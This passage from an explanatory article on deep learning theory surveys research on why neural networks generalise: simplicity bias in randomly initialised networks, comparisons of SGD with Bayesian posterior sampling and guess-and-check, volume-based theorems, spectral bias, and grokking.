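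The researchers trained each network on 64 of the 128 rows until it got all of them right, then tested it on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points for each target. On simple targets, networks with σ_w = 8 made significantly more test errors than networks with σ_w = 1. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and both kinds of network did badly on the most complex ones.

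With σ_w = 1, the function that training found most often was typically simpler than the target, while with σ_w = 8 the functions were typically more complex than the target. The stronger simplicity bias at σ_w = 1 can therefore lead a network to leave out part of the rule, even though it gives much better results on simple targets.

### Why a modest weakening brings overfitting back

Mingard and colleagues estimate that even at σ_w = 8, the simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. But complex functions are so numerous that this bias isn't enough to offset their number.

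There are 2^K strings of K bits, so the number of functions whose shortest description has K bits grows roughly as 2^K. At σ_w = 1, the probability of each one falls as about 2^(−K). Multiplying the two gives the probability that a random draw has complexity K:

P(K) ≈ 2^K × 2^(−K) = constant

The researchers measured P(K) and found it nearly flat at σ_w = 1 but heavily concentrated on complex functions at σ_w = 8. Zipf's law leads to the same conclusion as the formula, because the functions ranked 2 and 3, those ranked 4 to 7, those ranked 8 to 15 and so on have roughly equal total probabilities, although each group has twice as many members as the one before.

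A simplified calculation shows how little it takes to upset this balance. Suppose that exactly 2^K functions have complexity K, for every K from 0 to 127, and that the probability of each is proportional to 2^(−*a*K). The target has a complexity of 50, and there are 64 training rows. A function unrelated to the target matches all 64 labels by luck with probability 2⁻⁶⁴. Comparing this with the probability of drawing the target itself gives:

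- With *a* = 1, a draw that fits the training rows is about 128 times as likely to be the target as an unrelated function.
- With *a* = 0.9, it is only about 5 times as likely to be the target.
- With *a* = 0.8, it is about 20 times as likely to be an unrelated function.

Unrelated functions get about half of the unseen rows wrong, so at *a* = 0.8 the learner is overfitting again. Real networks get worse more gradually, because the calculation leaves out functions that are nearly right. The tipping point also depends on the problem, since a weaker bias can be enough when the target is simpler or the training set is larger.

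Mingard and colleagues checked the mechanism by discarding every solution above a chosen complexity limit. Raising the limit beyond the target's complexity barely affected the networks with σ_w = 1, because they seldom found complex solutions. But the error of a learner that picks uniformly at random among the functions that fit the training data grew steadily as the limit rose.

The bias could also be too strong, which would make complex functions hard to find even when the data required them. The researchers couldn't strengthen the bias much in their networks, so they didn't test this. In *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) reports a proof that a prior following Zipf's law is necessary for efficient learning.

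### Comparing SGD with random draws

All of this concerns networks with random parameters, whereas people train networks with SGD. A larger σ_w also changes where SGD starts, so the poor results at σ_w = 8 might be due more to the training process than to the prior.

To separate the two, one can work out what would happen without SGD. Suppose somebody draws parameters at random and keeps only the draws that fit the training set S. The resulting distribution is the *Bayesian posterior*:

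P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits all the training data, and 0 otherwise

P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit the data. Dividing by it doesn't change their relative probabilities, so any preference among them comes from the prior. If one fitting function was a thousand times as likely as another before the data came in, it is still a thousand times as likely afterwards.

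Mingard and colleagues used this to predict how complex the functions found by SGD would be. A function that is wrong on a share ε of all inputs fits *m* random training examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)^*m*. With 64 examples, a function wrong on 10% of inputs fits about one training set in 850. For each level of complexity, the researchers averaged this probability over the most accurate functions they had found, then multiplied the average by P(K) as measured in untrained networks. The result captured the main trends in what SGD found, for both values of σ_w and for several targets and training-set sizes. This suggests that the prior accounts for most of the difference between the two settings.

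In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) made a more detailed comparison using real datasets. In their main experiment, they used SGD to train a million fully connected networks, each with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, to tell odd from even digits using 10,000 MNIST images. They recorded each network's answers on 100 test images and treated each of the roughly 10³⁰ possible lists of answers as a separate function. They counted how often each list appeared, and then drew a million lists from an estimate of the Bayesian posterior.

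The two distributions were very similar. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. The 913 functions that both methods found made up 97.70% of the SGD results and 99.96% of the posterior draws. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods, and the two estimates of a function's probability typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The match was reasonable to strong on pictures of clothing, film reviews and radar data, and with four variants of SGD. The researchers conclude that SGD is not the main source of the bias that lets these networks generalise.

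Their explanation is that functions with a high prior probability take up much more of the parameter space, so SGD is more likely to find them. If the volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, the exact path SGD takes makes little difference. The match should then weaken when the volumes are more alike, and it did when the researchers randomised 20% of the training labels. Average error was 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.80% for the posterior. The functions found by both methods still accounted for 99.3% of the posterior draws, but only 24.3% of the trained networks.

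Training choices have some effect even with clean labels. With Adam, a common variant of SGD, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Mingard and colleagues distinguish between two questions: why large networks generalise at all, and how to make them generalise better. A difference of this size matters for the second question but is small compared with the 50% error expected from guessing.

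### Limits of the comparison

The researchers couldn't compute the posterior by drawing network parameters, since practically no draw would fit 10,000 images. Instead, they modelled an infinitely wide network with a Gaussian process. With squared-error loss, they could sample from it directly. With cross-entropy, the more usual loss for classifiers, they needed a further approximation, and the match was looser.

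The researchers also had to keep the tasks small, with two classes and at most 100 test inputs, because doubling the test set roughly squares the number of networks one has to train. They treat two networks as the same function if they agree on every test input, even if they differ on others. They could measure SGD's probabilities only for functions it reached, so they couldn't directly check their conjecture that SGD avoids high-error functions as strongly as the posterior does.

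The most important limitation is probably that a Gaussian process of this kind doesn't learn features, which Wilson sees as largely what sets neural networks apart. Mingard finds that SGD approximates Bayesian inference in wide networks, but the approximation fails when networks learn features. The comparison therefore shows that the prior can explain good generalisation on fairly easy tasks with wide networks. It is much weaker evidence about networks whose performance depends on the features they learn.

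### Design choices behind the bias

The tanh experiments show that a neural network need not be strongly biased towards simplicity. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of a network that produce this bias. They gave small networks random weights and ran them on a grid of points, so that a network with two inputs produced a greyscale picture. They measured the complexity of the pictures using Lempel-Ziv compression and two methods that break a picture into simpler components. Under one of these methods, a picture counts as complex if reproducing it takes many high-frequency waves. The three kinds of measure agreed closely.

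ReLU networks almost always produced simple pictures, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh or sine units, complexity rose sharply as the networks became deeper or their weights larger. Two other common components lowered complexity: *layer normalisation*, which rescales the values inside a layer to a standard range, and *residual connections*, which add a layer's input to its output. Complexity rose when networks multiplied internal values together, as the attention layers of language models do.

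Making the layers wider had no effect on complexity. Extra units therefore let a network represent more functions without changing which ones it favours. This helps explain why adding parameters doesn't have to cause overfitting.

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no bias towards any frequency. With random weights, it produces images that look like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but the researchers call it practically useless because it lacks any bias in complexity. So gradient descent doesn't give every network a useful bias, though they accept that it may add biases of its own.

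### Tasks that the bias doesn't suit

If the bias comes from design choices, whether it helps depends on how well those choices suit the task. Teney and colleagues tested this with sums that wrap around like the hours on a clock. Given a list of whole numbers, the network had to predict whether their sum, after wrapping around at M, fell in the lower half of the range. The smaller M is, the more often the right answer switches as the sum grows. ReLU networks solved only the easiest version, M = 10. For M = 7 and M = 4, they could fit the training data perfectly but failed on new examples. Some networks with other units solved all three versions after the researchers tuned how strongly the units responded.

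In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues extended this to more than 20 datasets. They optimised the *activation function*, the response curve of the network's units, for each dataset. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed curve, and an outer loop adjusted the curve to improve results on held-out data. If ReLU's bias already suits a dataset, the search should find little to improve.

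For classifying images, the search found very little. It started from ReLU and arrived at a slightly smoothed version resembling GELU, a curve already in wide use. But when the same images were used for regression, where the network outputs the digit as a quantity instead of choosing among ten classes, the designed curves were clearly better, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions.

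Across 16 sets of tabular data, such as records of house sales or loans, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than *boosted decision trees*, an older method that combines many small flowcharts. Designed curves closed the gap. They let the networks make abrupt jumps, which suit data where a small change, such as moving to the next day of the week, can change the answer completely. But on some of the datasets simple functions worked best and ReLU networks did quite well, so tabular data is too varied for a general verdict.

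A further experiment used collages that each combined a handwritten digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph. In training, either half was enough to predict the label. ReLU networks relied entirely on the digits, and their accuracy was no better than chance when only the photograph predicted the label. Replacing ReLU with a designed activation function shifted the networks towards the photographs, though with long enough training they again relied mainly on the simpler features. The search for that function had used held-out collages in which only the photograph predicted the label, so people had specified which half mattered.

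Teney and colleagues suggest that ReLU suits image classification well because researchers settled on such components by trial and error, largely on vision tasks. If so, the match between networks and data partly reflects human selection. The bias is still real, but success on familiar tasks is then weaker evidence about how networks will do on unfamiliar ones.

### From tiny networks to large ones

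Valle Pérez and colleagues checked some of these findings on a larger scale. They ran randomly initialised four-layer convolutional networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and recorded the labels. They measured complexity by the *critical sample ratio*, the share of images for which a small change to the pixels can change the label. The more probable labellings were again simpler.

Mingard and colleagues repeated their σ_w experiment on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with fully connected tanh networks. Test error rose with σ_w and with depth, and networks with larger σ_w were more likely to produce complex functions before training. When the researchers corrupted 25% or 50% of the MNIST labels, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of networks more strongly biased towards simple functions shrank, as it had with complex Boolean targets. These systems were too big for the full Bayesian calculation,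 so the researchers inferred that the same mechanism is at work from the similarity of the results.

The evidence for language models comes from untrained networks. Teney and colleagues gave GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, random weights and had it produce sequences of 100 tokens. The sequences were fairly simple on average. Switching to ReLU units made them simpler, and switching to tanh or sine units made them more complex, much as in the small networks. This suggests that transformers get the bias from the same components, but it is weak evidence about which functions they compute after training on trillions of tokens. Pretraining also differs from training in the Boolean experiments because it doesn't select among functions that fit the data perfectly. Mingard and colleagues think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that training adds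 to the initial simplicity bias.

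## Networks drawn at random instead of trained

Mingard and colleagues had to use a Gaussian process in place of real networks when they compared SGD with random draws. Other researchers have since drawn the parameters of real networks at random and kept the networks that fit the training data. If these generalise as well as trained networks, the bias must come from the *architecture* (how the units are arranged and connected) and the distribution the parameters are drawn from. If trained networks generalise better, gradient descent adds a bias of its own.

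### Guess and check

Researchers call the procedure *guess and check*. It works as follows:

1. Choose an architecture and a range for the parameters, such as −1 to 1.
2. Draw every parameter at random from that range.
3. Run the network on the training examples. If it gets even one wrong, discard the whole network and return to step 2.
4. Keep the first network that gets them all right, and measure its accuracy on test examples.

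Each draw is independent of the others, so drawing a network that nearly fits the training data helps no more than drawing one that fits none of it. All parameter settings that fit are equally likely to be drawn. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, point out that this procedure amounts to sampling from the Bayesian posterior.

Guess and check also measures the volume of the networks that fit the data. If one draw in 50,000 fits, these networks fill about 1/50,000 of the parameter range.

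The drawback of guess and check is the number of attempts it needs. Somebody who labelled *n* images by tossing a coin would get them all right with probability 1/2ⁿ, so succeeding would take about 65,000 attempts on average for 16 images, 4.3 billion for 32, and more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ for the 10,000 images in the earlier MNIST comparison. Networks whose bias suits the task succeed more often than coin tosses, but the number of attempts still grows far too quickly on realistic problems. Experiments with guess and check have therefore used two classes and at most a few dozen training images.

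### Random networks that generalise

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, reported that networks found by guess and check reach test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD when there are few training examples. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with over 10,000 parameters, and 2 to 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. In slides on the work, they note that LeNet can fit all the training images while misclassifying 10,000 test images, much like the poisoned networks described earlier. But random draws that fit the training images did much better than linear models.

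The researchers took this as support for the volume hypothesis. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) quotes them as saying that the bias "may arise from the volume disparity of different basins in the loss landscape". A *basin* is a region of parameter space where the loss is low. If the basins that generalise well are much larger than those that generalise badly, gradient descent can end up in a good one without any special tendency to favour it.

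However, SGD and guess and check give comparable results only among networks with similar training loss. Two networks can classify every training image correctly and still have different losses, because the loss also depends on how far the right answer's score exceeds the others. Chiang and colleagues first adjusted for the overall size of the weights, since doubling the weights in one layer lowers the loss of a correct network without changing any of its answers. They then sorted the networks into bins by adjusted loss and compared the two methods within each bin. According to the slides, SGD would do much better without this sorting, because most networks found by guess and check have higher losses. This is a large concession, because if SGD regularly reaches low-loss networks that random draws seldom produce, and those networks generalise better, then reaching them is part of what SGD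 contributes.

For larger training sets, the researchers used methods that search for a fit without computing gradients. One of them, Pattern Search, changes a single parameter at a time. Test accuracy was again similar to SGD's. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't directly support the volume hypothesis, since these methods improve on earlier attempts instead of drawing a new network at random each time. The result is consistent with Huang and colleagues' finding that 13 different training methods all generalised fairly well.

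### The effect of initialisation

The main challenge came from Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*. They repeated the comparison with 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7, collecting 2,000 LeNets per method that fit the images. With starting weights between −1 and 1, as in the original study, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. But with a standard choice of starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%.

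SGD works poorly when its starting weights are drawn from the range −1 to 1, because the network's outputs are then very large. As soon as the network gets all 16 images right, these large outputs push the loss close to zero. The gradients almost vanish and SGD practically stops, even if the *decision boundary*, where the network's answer switches from 0 to 7, is still close to some of the training images. The usual remedy, *Kaiming initialisation*, scales each layer's starting weights according to the number of inputs its units receive. The loss then stays high enough for SGD to keep moving the boundary away from the images after the network gets them all right.

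Guess and check doesn't benefit from this, because rescaling a layer's weights doesn't change a ReLU network's answers. The original experiment therefore compared guess and check at its normal strength with SGD that stopped too early.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found. These already fit all 16 images, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case, and they ended up about as good as networks trained in the ordinary way. In another test, they stopped SGD after a single pass through the data, when the networks it trained had losses similar to those of the random networks. The SGD networks still did better on average than random networks in the same loss bin.

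They conclude that the best networks occupy only a small part of the volume that fits the data, and that SGD finds them anyway. This contradicts the volume hypothesis as a full explanation of why trained networks generalise so well. A weaker version is still consistent with the results, because the average random network that fits 16 images classifies 82.8% of new ones correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing, and an architecture with no useful bias could not do that.

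SGD doesn't always find the best solution available. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* compares networks trained on 1%, 10% and 100% of MNIST. The networks trained on more data also fit the smallest set of 600 images, but training on those 600 images alone never produced them. The proposed explanation is that the worse solutions, which training does find, fill far more of the parameter space. With few examples, SGD seems to generalise better than a typical network that fits the data, but still falls well short of the best one.

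### Making networks wider or deeper

If gradient descent and architecture both matter, changing the network's size might affect their contributions differently. Peleg and Hein tested this with LeNet, a small *ResNet* (a network with residual connections) and a fully connected network, using pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. If a change affects both SGD and guess-and-check, it probably works through the architecture, but if it affects only SGD, it must work through the training process.

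Wider networks did better with SGD in every case. With guess and check, test accuracy stayed about the same, apart from a slight gain for the narrowest LeNets on CIFAR-10. The chance that a random network fit the data didn't change either. These results agree with Teney and colleagues' finding that width doesn't affect the complexity of untrained networks. With more width, SGD found boundaries further from the training images, which probably explains at least some of its higher accuracy.

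Chiang and colleagues reported that wider networks also generalise better when found by guess and check. Peleg and Hein attribute their different result to how the earlier study adjusted the loss. It divided the network's output by the size of the weights, which gives a poor estimate of the distance from the decision boundary when networks differ in width. When Peleg and Hein divided by the steepness of the output instead, the trend within a loss bin reversed, and wider random networks did worse. Because the trend's direction depends on the adjustment, it is weak evidence for either side, so they based their main conclusions on plain test accuracy.

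The benefit of width may be specific to the way people train networks today. When Peleg and Hein trained the narrowest network on 400 images instead of a few dozen, it generalised well. Good parameter settings therefore exist even at that size, but SGD doesn't find them with less data. The researchers ask whether a different training method could find them. If so, the trend towards larger networks would partly reflect a weakness of SGD.

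Depth had the opposite effect, with guess and check doing worse with each added layer. SGD either did worse too or stayed level, depending on the task. With LeNet, SGD could make up for the extra layers when distinguishing 0 from 7, but not on harder pairs such as 3 and 5. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the harm to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks do very well with enough data. They suspect that deep networks found by guess and check would also do well with enough data, but testing this would take too much computation.

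Random deep networks also fit the training images less often, which Peleg and Hein take as a sign that they compute more complex functions. That may be right, but Teney and colleagues found that random ReLU networks stay simple at any depth. Some deep random networks may instead give almost every image the same answer, which would make them very simple but unable to fit a training set with two classes.

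### Matrix factorisation

Mathematicians can study guess and check without running it if the problem is simple enough. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize* (2025) does this for *matrix factorisation*, a common test case for theories of deep learning. For example, a learner might have to fill in a table of film ratings, with a row for each viewer and a column for each film, in which most entries are missing. It represents the table as a product of several matrices. Each matrix acts as one layer of a network, so the number of matrices is the depth and the size of the inner ones is the width. The study also covers a version with non-linear units between the layers.

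The study proves that guess and check generalises worse as width increases, and that in this setting it is worse than gradient descent. It also proves that guess and check generalises better as depth increases. Its experiments support this contrast between width and depth.

Standard facts about random matrices suggest why. In a product of very wide random matrices, each entry of the table is a sum of many random terms, and the entries are almost independent, so knowing some ratings reveals almost nothing about the rest. A product of many random matrices, by contrast, tends towards a table of *rank one*, in which each entry is a number for the viewer multiplied by a number for the film. If the true table has such a simple structure, a deep random product that fits the known entries will probably get the missing ones roughly right.

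The result for depth conflicts with what Peleg and Hein found in image classifiers, where depth hurt guess and check. The results for width differ less, since extra width was harmful in one setting and made no difference in the other. Both depth results could be right, because a deep product of random matrices favours a kind of simplicity that suits the factorisation problem, and there is no reason to expect the same kind to suit classifying pictures of birds and ships. But the conflict does rule out any general rule that depth improves or worsens the bias of random networks. In both studies, gradient descent has an advantage in wide networks that random draws lack.

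### Why a small network takes up so much room

These results do not explain why random networks that fit the data should generalise. Buzaglo and colleagues prove that such networks generalise when a small network could have produced the labels.

The first part concerns guess and check in general. Suppose a random draw computes exactly the right rule with probability *p*. Such a network turns up after about 1/*p* draws, and it passes the check for any correctly labelled training set, so the procedure rarely runs much longer than that. In effect, it picks from a list of about 1/*p* candidates that existed before anyone looked at the data. A candidate that is wrong on a share ε of inputs fits *N* random examples with a probability of at most e^(−ε*N*). The expected number of bad candidates that pass is therefore at most about (1/*p*) × e^(−ε*N*), which becomes tiny as *N* grows. The theorem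 guarantees an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

*N* > [ ln(1/*p*) + 3 ln(2/δ) ] / ε

For example, if one draw in a million computes the right rule, 249 training examples are enough to bring the error below 10% with 95% confidence.

The second part shows that *p* is larger than one might expect. Suppose each weight can take only *Q* values, one of which is zero. The right rule needs a network with ten inputs and two hidden units, but the learner draws networks with 100 hidden units and 1,100 weights. A large network computes the right rule if two of its hidden units copy the small network and the other 98 have outgoing weights of zero. This fixes 20 incoming and 100 outgoing weights. The other 980 weights can take any value because they lead into units disconnected from the output. The probability *p* is therefore at least *Q*⁻¹²⁰. A rule that requires exact values for all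 1,100 weights is far less likely to be drawn.

This explains much of the simplicity bias of random networks. A simple rule leaves most of the weights unconstrained, and each unconstrained weight multiplies the number of large networks that compute that rule. The number of training examples needed then grows in proportion to the 120 constrained weights rather than all 1,100. Under these conditions, a version of the volume hypothesis is a theorem: among networks that fit the data, the share with an error above ε shrinks exponentially as the training set grows.

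The argument relies on weights that take a limited number of values. If weights can be any real number in a range, the chance that one of them is exactly zero is zero, and so is *p*. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, replace exact copies with near copies, which do have volume. They consider a ReLU network *W* units wide and *D* layers deep, drawn uniformly from all those that match the training outputs to within a small tolerance. They assume that some smaller network, *w* units wide and *d* layers deep, explains the data. One can turn the small network into a large volume of large ones as follows:

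1. Lengthen the small network to *D* layers by adding layers that pass its results along.
2. In each layer of the large network, choose *w* units to do the small network's work. The weights between them need only be close to the originals, so each can lie anywhere in a short interval.
3. Switch off the other units. Give each one a large negative constant as part of its input, and keep the weights that reach it from the working units small. Its total input is then negative, so the ReLU outputs zero.
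4. Let every weight that leads out of a switched-off unit take any value in the full range. It only ever multiplies a zero.

If *W* is 1,000 and *w* is 10, a typical layer has a million weights. Only the 10,000 weights leading out of the ten working units and the layer's 1,000 constants have to stay within short intervals. The other 990,000 weights are free. Across the whole network, the number of constrained values grows as *wWD*, while the total number of weights grows as *W*²*D*.

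Each constrained value reduces the volume by some factor. That factor gets worse with the depth of the small network, because a slight error in an early layer can grow in every layer after it, so the intervals have to be shorter. Together, the near copies fill a share of the parameter space of at least roughly e^(−*wdWD*), if one ignores constants and logarithms. Networks that are wrong on more than a share *t* of inputs, and still fit all *n* training examples, fill at most about e^(−*tn*) on average. The near copies dominate once *tn* is larger than *wdWD*, which gives

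error ≲ *wdWD* / *n*

up to constants and logarithmic factors.

### What the theorem assumes about the world

The key assumption is that a small network of the same kind explains the data. The basic theorem requires every label to be correct and this small network to match the true function closely wherever inputs can occur. Nobody has to know what that network is, and the bound holds for the smallest one that works. But if the true function needs a network nearly as large as the one being drawn, the advantage disappears. The theorem therefore shows how an architecture can lead to good predictions when the world is simple in this sense, but it does not explain why the world should be simple.

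Madhow and Wang also allow for some wrong labels. Their proof adds a small piece of network that produces a narrow spike at each wrong label, similar to the spikes in benign overfitting. With *m* wrong labels, the bound becomes roughly *W*(*wD* + *m*)*d* / *n*. If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, the bound levels off at around *W* times that share, and only over a limited range of training-set sizes. For a network 1,000 units wide, the bound therefore guarantees nothing unless fewer than about one label in a thousand is wrong. Zhang and colleagues randomised a far larger share of CIFAR-10 labels, and trained networks still did much better than chance.

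Even with perfect labels, the bound requires many examples. For a small network 10 units wide and 3 layers deep inside one 1,000 units wide and 10 layers deep, *wdWD* is 300,000. The bound is therefore useful only with more than 300,000 examples, and the constants it leaves out raise this further. That can still be far fewer than the large network's roughly nine million weights, so the result applies to some overparameterised networks, but it can't explain the experiments with 16 images. The bound also gets weaker as *W* and *D* grow, so although it shows that oversized networks need not be disastrous, it doesn't explain why they often work better.

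Both theorems are about error on new inputs from the same source as the training data, so they don't distinguish the intended rule from a shortcut such as the location rule for stars and moons. If anything, the volume argument favours whichever rule a smaller network can compute, which may well be the shortcut.

### How much comes from each source

On the task of telling 0 from 7, guessing gives about 50% accuracy, random networks that fit the training data reach 82.8%, and well-trained networks reach 96.3%. About 70% of the improvement over guessing therefore comes from the architecture and the training examples, without gradient descent. But SGD removes nearly four-fifths of the errors that the random networks make.

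SGD seems to contribute less in the experiment by Mingard and colleagues with 10,000 images, where the estimated posterior did slightly better than SGD. Peleg and Hein object that the estimate assumes infinitely wide networks and so doesn't apply to practical ones. The amount of data may also matter, since *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) observes that the experiments for and against the hypothesis used training sets of different sizes. Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem gives a reason to expect the gap between SGD and random sampling to close with more data. Where its assumptions hold, nearly all the networks that fit a large enough training set generalise well, so SGD can improve on random sampling only slightly.

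No single percentage can describe how much of generalisation comes from architecture and how much from gradient descent, because the two interact. In LeNet, SGD contributes almost nothing when the starting weights are badly scaled, a great deal when they are well scaled, and even more when the network is also wide. There is fairly strong evidence that architecture alone keeps small networks away from the disastrous solutions that poisoning can reach, and that gradient descent improves on the typical solution when data are scarce. Guess and check is infeasible for networks of practical size that learn their own features, so any estimate of the split for them is extrapolated from much easier problems.

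## The order in which simple and complex solutions are learned

Guess and check produces a finished network in a single draw, but gradient descent passes through thousands of intermediate networks, which researchers can test. In most such experiments, the network learns simple patterns before more complicated ones. Small networks learning arithmetic seem to do the reverse, since they memorise their examples first and generalise long afterwards.

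### Patterns before noise

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 after randomising between 20% and 80% of the training labels. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before training accuracy was high, then fell as the networks went on to fit the random labels. The networks had first learned what the correctly labelled images had in common. If they had memorised the examples one by one, they would have fitted the true and random labels at about the same rate.

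Their measure of simplicity was the critical sample ratio, which Valle Pérez and colleagues later used on untrained networks. Here it was the share of images whose predicted label a change of at most 0.3 per pixel could alter, on a scale from 0 to 255. This share grew during training, and it grew most as the network moved from learning the real pattern to fitting the random labels.

In another experiment, the researchers trained 100 networks for a single pass through the data, each from a different starting point, and recorded which of 1,000 examples each network got wrong. With real data, nearly all the networks got certain examples right and certain others wrong. When the researchers replaced the images with noise, the examples differed in difficulty only about as much as chance would produce. The easy examples in the real data presumably follow a widely shared pattern.

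Fitting patterns and fitting noise are also partly separable. *Dropout*, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, made it much harder for networks to memorise random labels but did not lower their accuracy on real images.

### Low frequencies before high ones

One can measure the simplicity of a curve by how quickly it wiggles. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer ReLU network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves:

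target(*z*) = Σ *A*ᵢ sin(2π*k*ᵢ*z* + φᵢ), with *k*ᵢ = 5, 10, …, 50

Here *k*ᵢ is the number of times a wave repeats between *z* = 0 and *z* = 1, and *A*ᵢ is its height. The network learned the waves in order of frequency, from 5 to 50. The order stayed the same even when the researchers made the fastest wave ten times as high as the slowest, so that the fast waves contributed most of the error. Researchers call this tendency to learn low frequencies first *spectral bias*.

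The order in which networks learn simple and complex solutions is related to the volumes discussed in the previous section. When Rahaman and colleagues moved all the parameters of a trained network further and further in random directions, the high-frequency parts of the learned curve broke down much sooner than the low-frequency parts. Parameters have to fit together more precisely to produce high frequencies, so the settings that do this fill a smaller region of parameter space.

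They found the same order on MNIST, where they added high-frequency noise to the correct outputs for two classes of digits. The network matched the noise-free outputs around the 200th training step and fitted the noise afterwards.

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, offer a mathematical explanation based on a theory of very wide networks. They prove that the error can be split into components that each shrink at a constant rate of their own, and in the case they worked out, the simpler components shrink faster. Suppose the error in a simple component halves every 10 steps and the error in a complex one halves every 1,000. After 100 steps, about 0.1% of the first error is left, compared with 93% of the second. If training stops there, the learned function is almost purely simple, even though nobody specified that it should be.

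The standard iterative methods of linear algebra fit high frequencies before low ones, the opposite of neural networks, according to *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025). The paper describes spectral bias as a serious handicap for networks used to solve equations whose solutions contain a wide range of frequencies. Lower frequencies don't always mean better classifiers either. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) confirmed the bias in modern image classifiers, but changes that raised test accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall and lower frequencies only near each class's examples.

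### Linear rules and simple statistics

Another approach compares a network with a simpler model. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, asked how much of a network's early success a *linear classifier* could account for. This is a linear model of the pixels that gives one answer if its total is above a threshold and the other if it is below. Their measure is

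explained performance = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)

where F is the network's prediction, Y the true label and L the linear classifier's prediction. The first term is the information, in bits, that the network's prediction gives about the label. The second is the information it still gives to somebody who already knows the linear classifier's prediction.

On a task that divided the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five, the linear classifier explained 80% of the network's performance when the network first matched its accuracy. A made-up classifier with the same accuracy but randomly scattered errors explained only 31%. The network had therefore learned much the same thing as the linear classifier, rather than reaching the same accuracy in a different way.

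As training continued, the network improved on the linear classifier but kept what the two had in common, even after it had fitted every training example. The same method gave similar results for more complex models. A six-layer network explained 72% of the early performance of an 18-layer one, compared with 40% for its random counterpart. Nakkiran and colleagues used plain SGD without weight decay or dropout, so the order doesn't depend on an explicit penalty for complexity. They warn that the network's decision boundary need not be close to linear early in training, since a complicated boundary can agree with a linear one on most real images.

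Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, measured simplicity by the order of the statistics a network relies on. The first-order statistics of a class of pictures are the average values of each pixel, the second-order statistics describe how pairs of pixels vary together, and higher orders involve three or more pixels at once. For every pair of CIFAR-10 classes, the researchers worked out the smallest edit that would give pictures of one class the first- and second-order statistics of the other. (In a milder version, which changes only individual pixel values, a Pekinese dog with the statistics of a goldfish is still plainly a dog, with slightly redder fur.)

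When images were edited to have the statistics of a different class, one type of network assigned over 40% of them to that class after 1,024 training steps. Random guessing would assign 10% to it, and a network that recognised the original objects would assign close to none. The effect faded with further training. Early in training, a network classifies many ordinary photographs correctly, but it relies on colour and texture statistics rather than on what people mean by a class such as "ship".

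They also tested Pythia, a series of language models from the research group EleutherAI with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. This is more direct evidence about language models than the earlier results from untrained GPT-2, because they could examine copies of the models saved throughout pretraining. They generated two kinds of nonsense text. The first matched only the frequency of each token in the training data, and the second also matched how often each token follows another. The models became best at predicting the first kind before the second. Both losses stopped falling between about 64 and 256 steps, then rose until about step 1,024, as the models came to rely on longer patterns that the nonsense lacked. The larger models later improved on the nonsense again, probably because they had learned to infer its statistics from the earlier part of each sequence.

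These four measures of simplicity differ from one another and from the description length used for Boolean functions. Because all four give the same order, the result is unlikely to be an artefact of any one of them.

### Grokking

The apparent exception comes from tables of arithmetic. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in tables such as division modulo 97, in which whole numbers wrap around at 97. Each number was a separate symbol, so the network had no information about digits or which numbers are next to each other. The researchers trained it on half of the table's 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries. The network had about 400,000 parameters, or roughly 86 for each training example.

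Training accuracy was nearly perfect before 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half of the table hardly changed for 100,000 steps, then rose to nearly perfect close to step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues named this delayed generalisation *grokking*. Anyone who had stopped training at step 10,000 would have concluded that the network had only memorised its examples.

The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. In a related task, combining reorderings of five objects, the network reached 99% accuracy on held-out entries even when trained on about a quarter of the table. But around that point, removing another 1% of the data increased the typical training time needed to reach that accuracy by 40–50%. With much more data, training and held-out accuracy rose at closer to the same time. The network failed to generalise on some tables. For *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, it never did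 so within the allotted time, even when trained on 95% of the entries.

### Adding with angles

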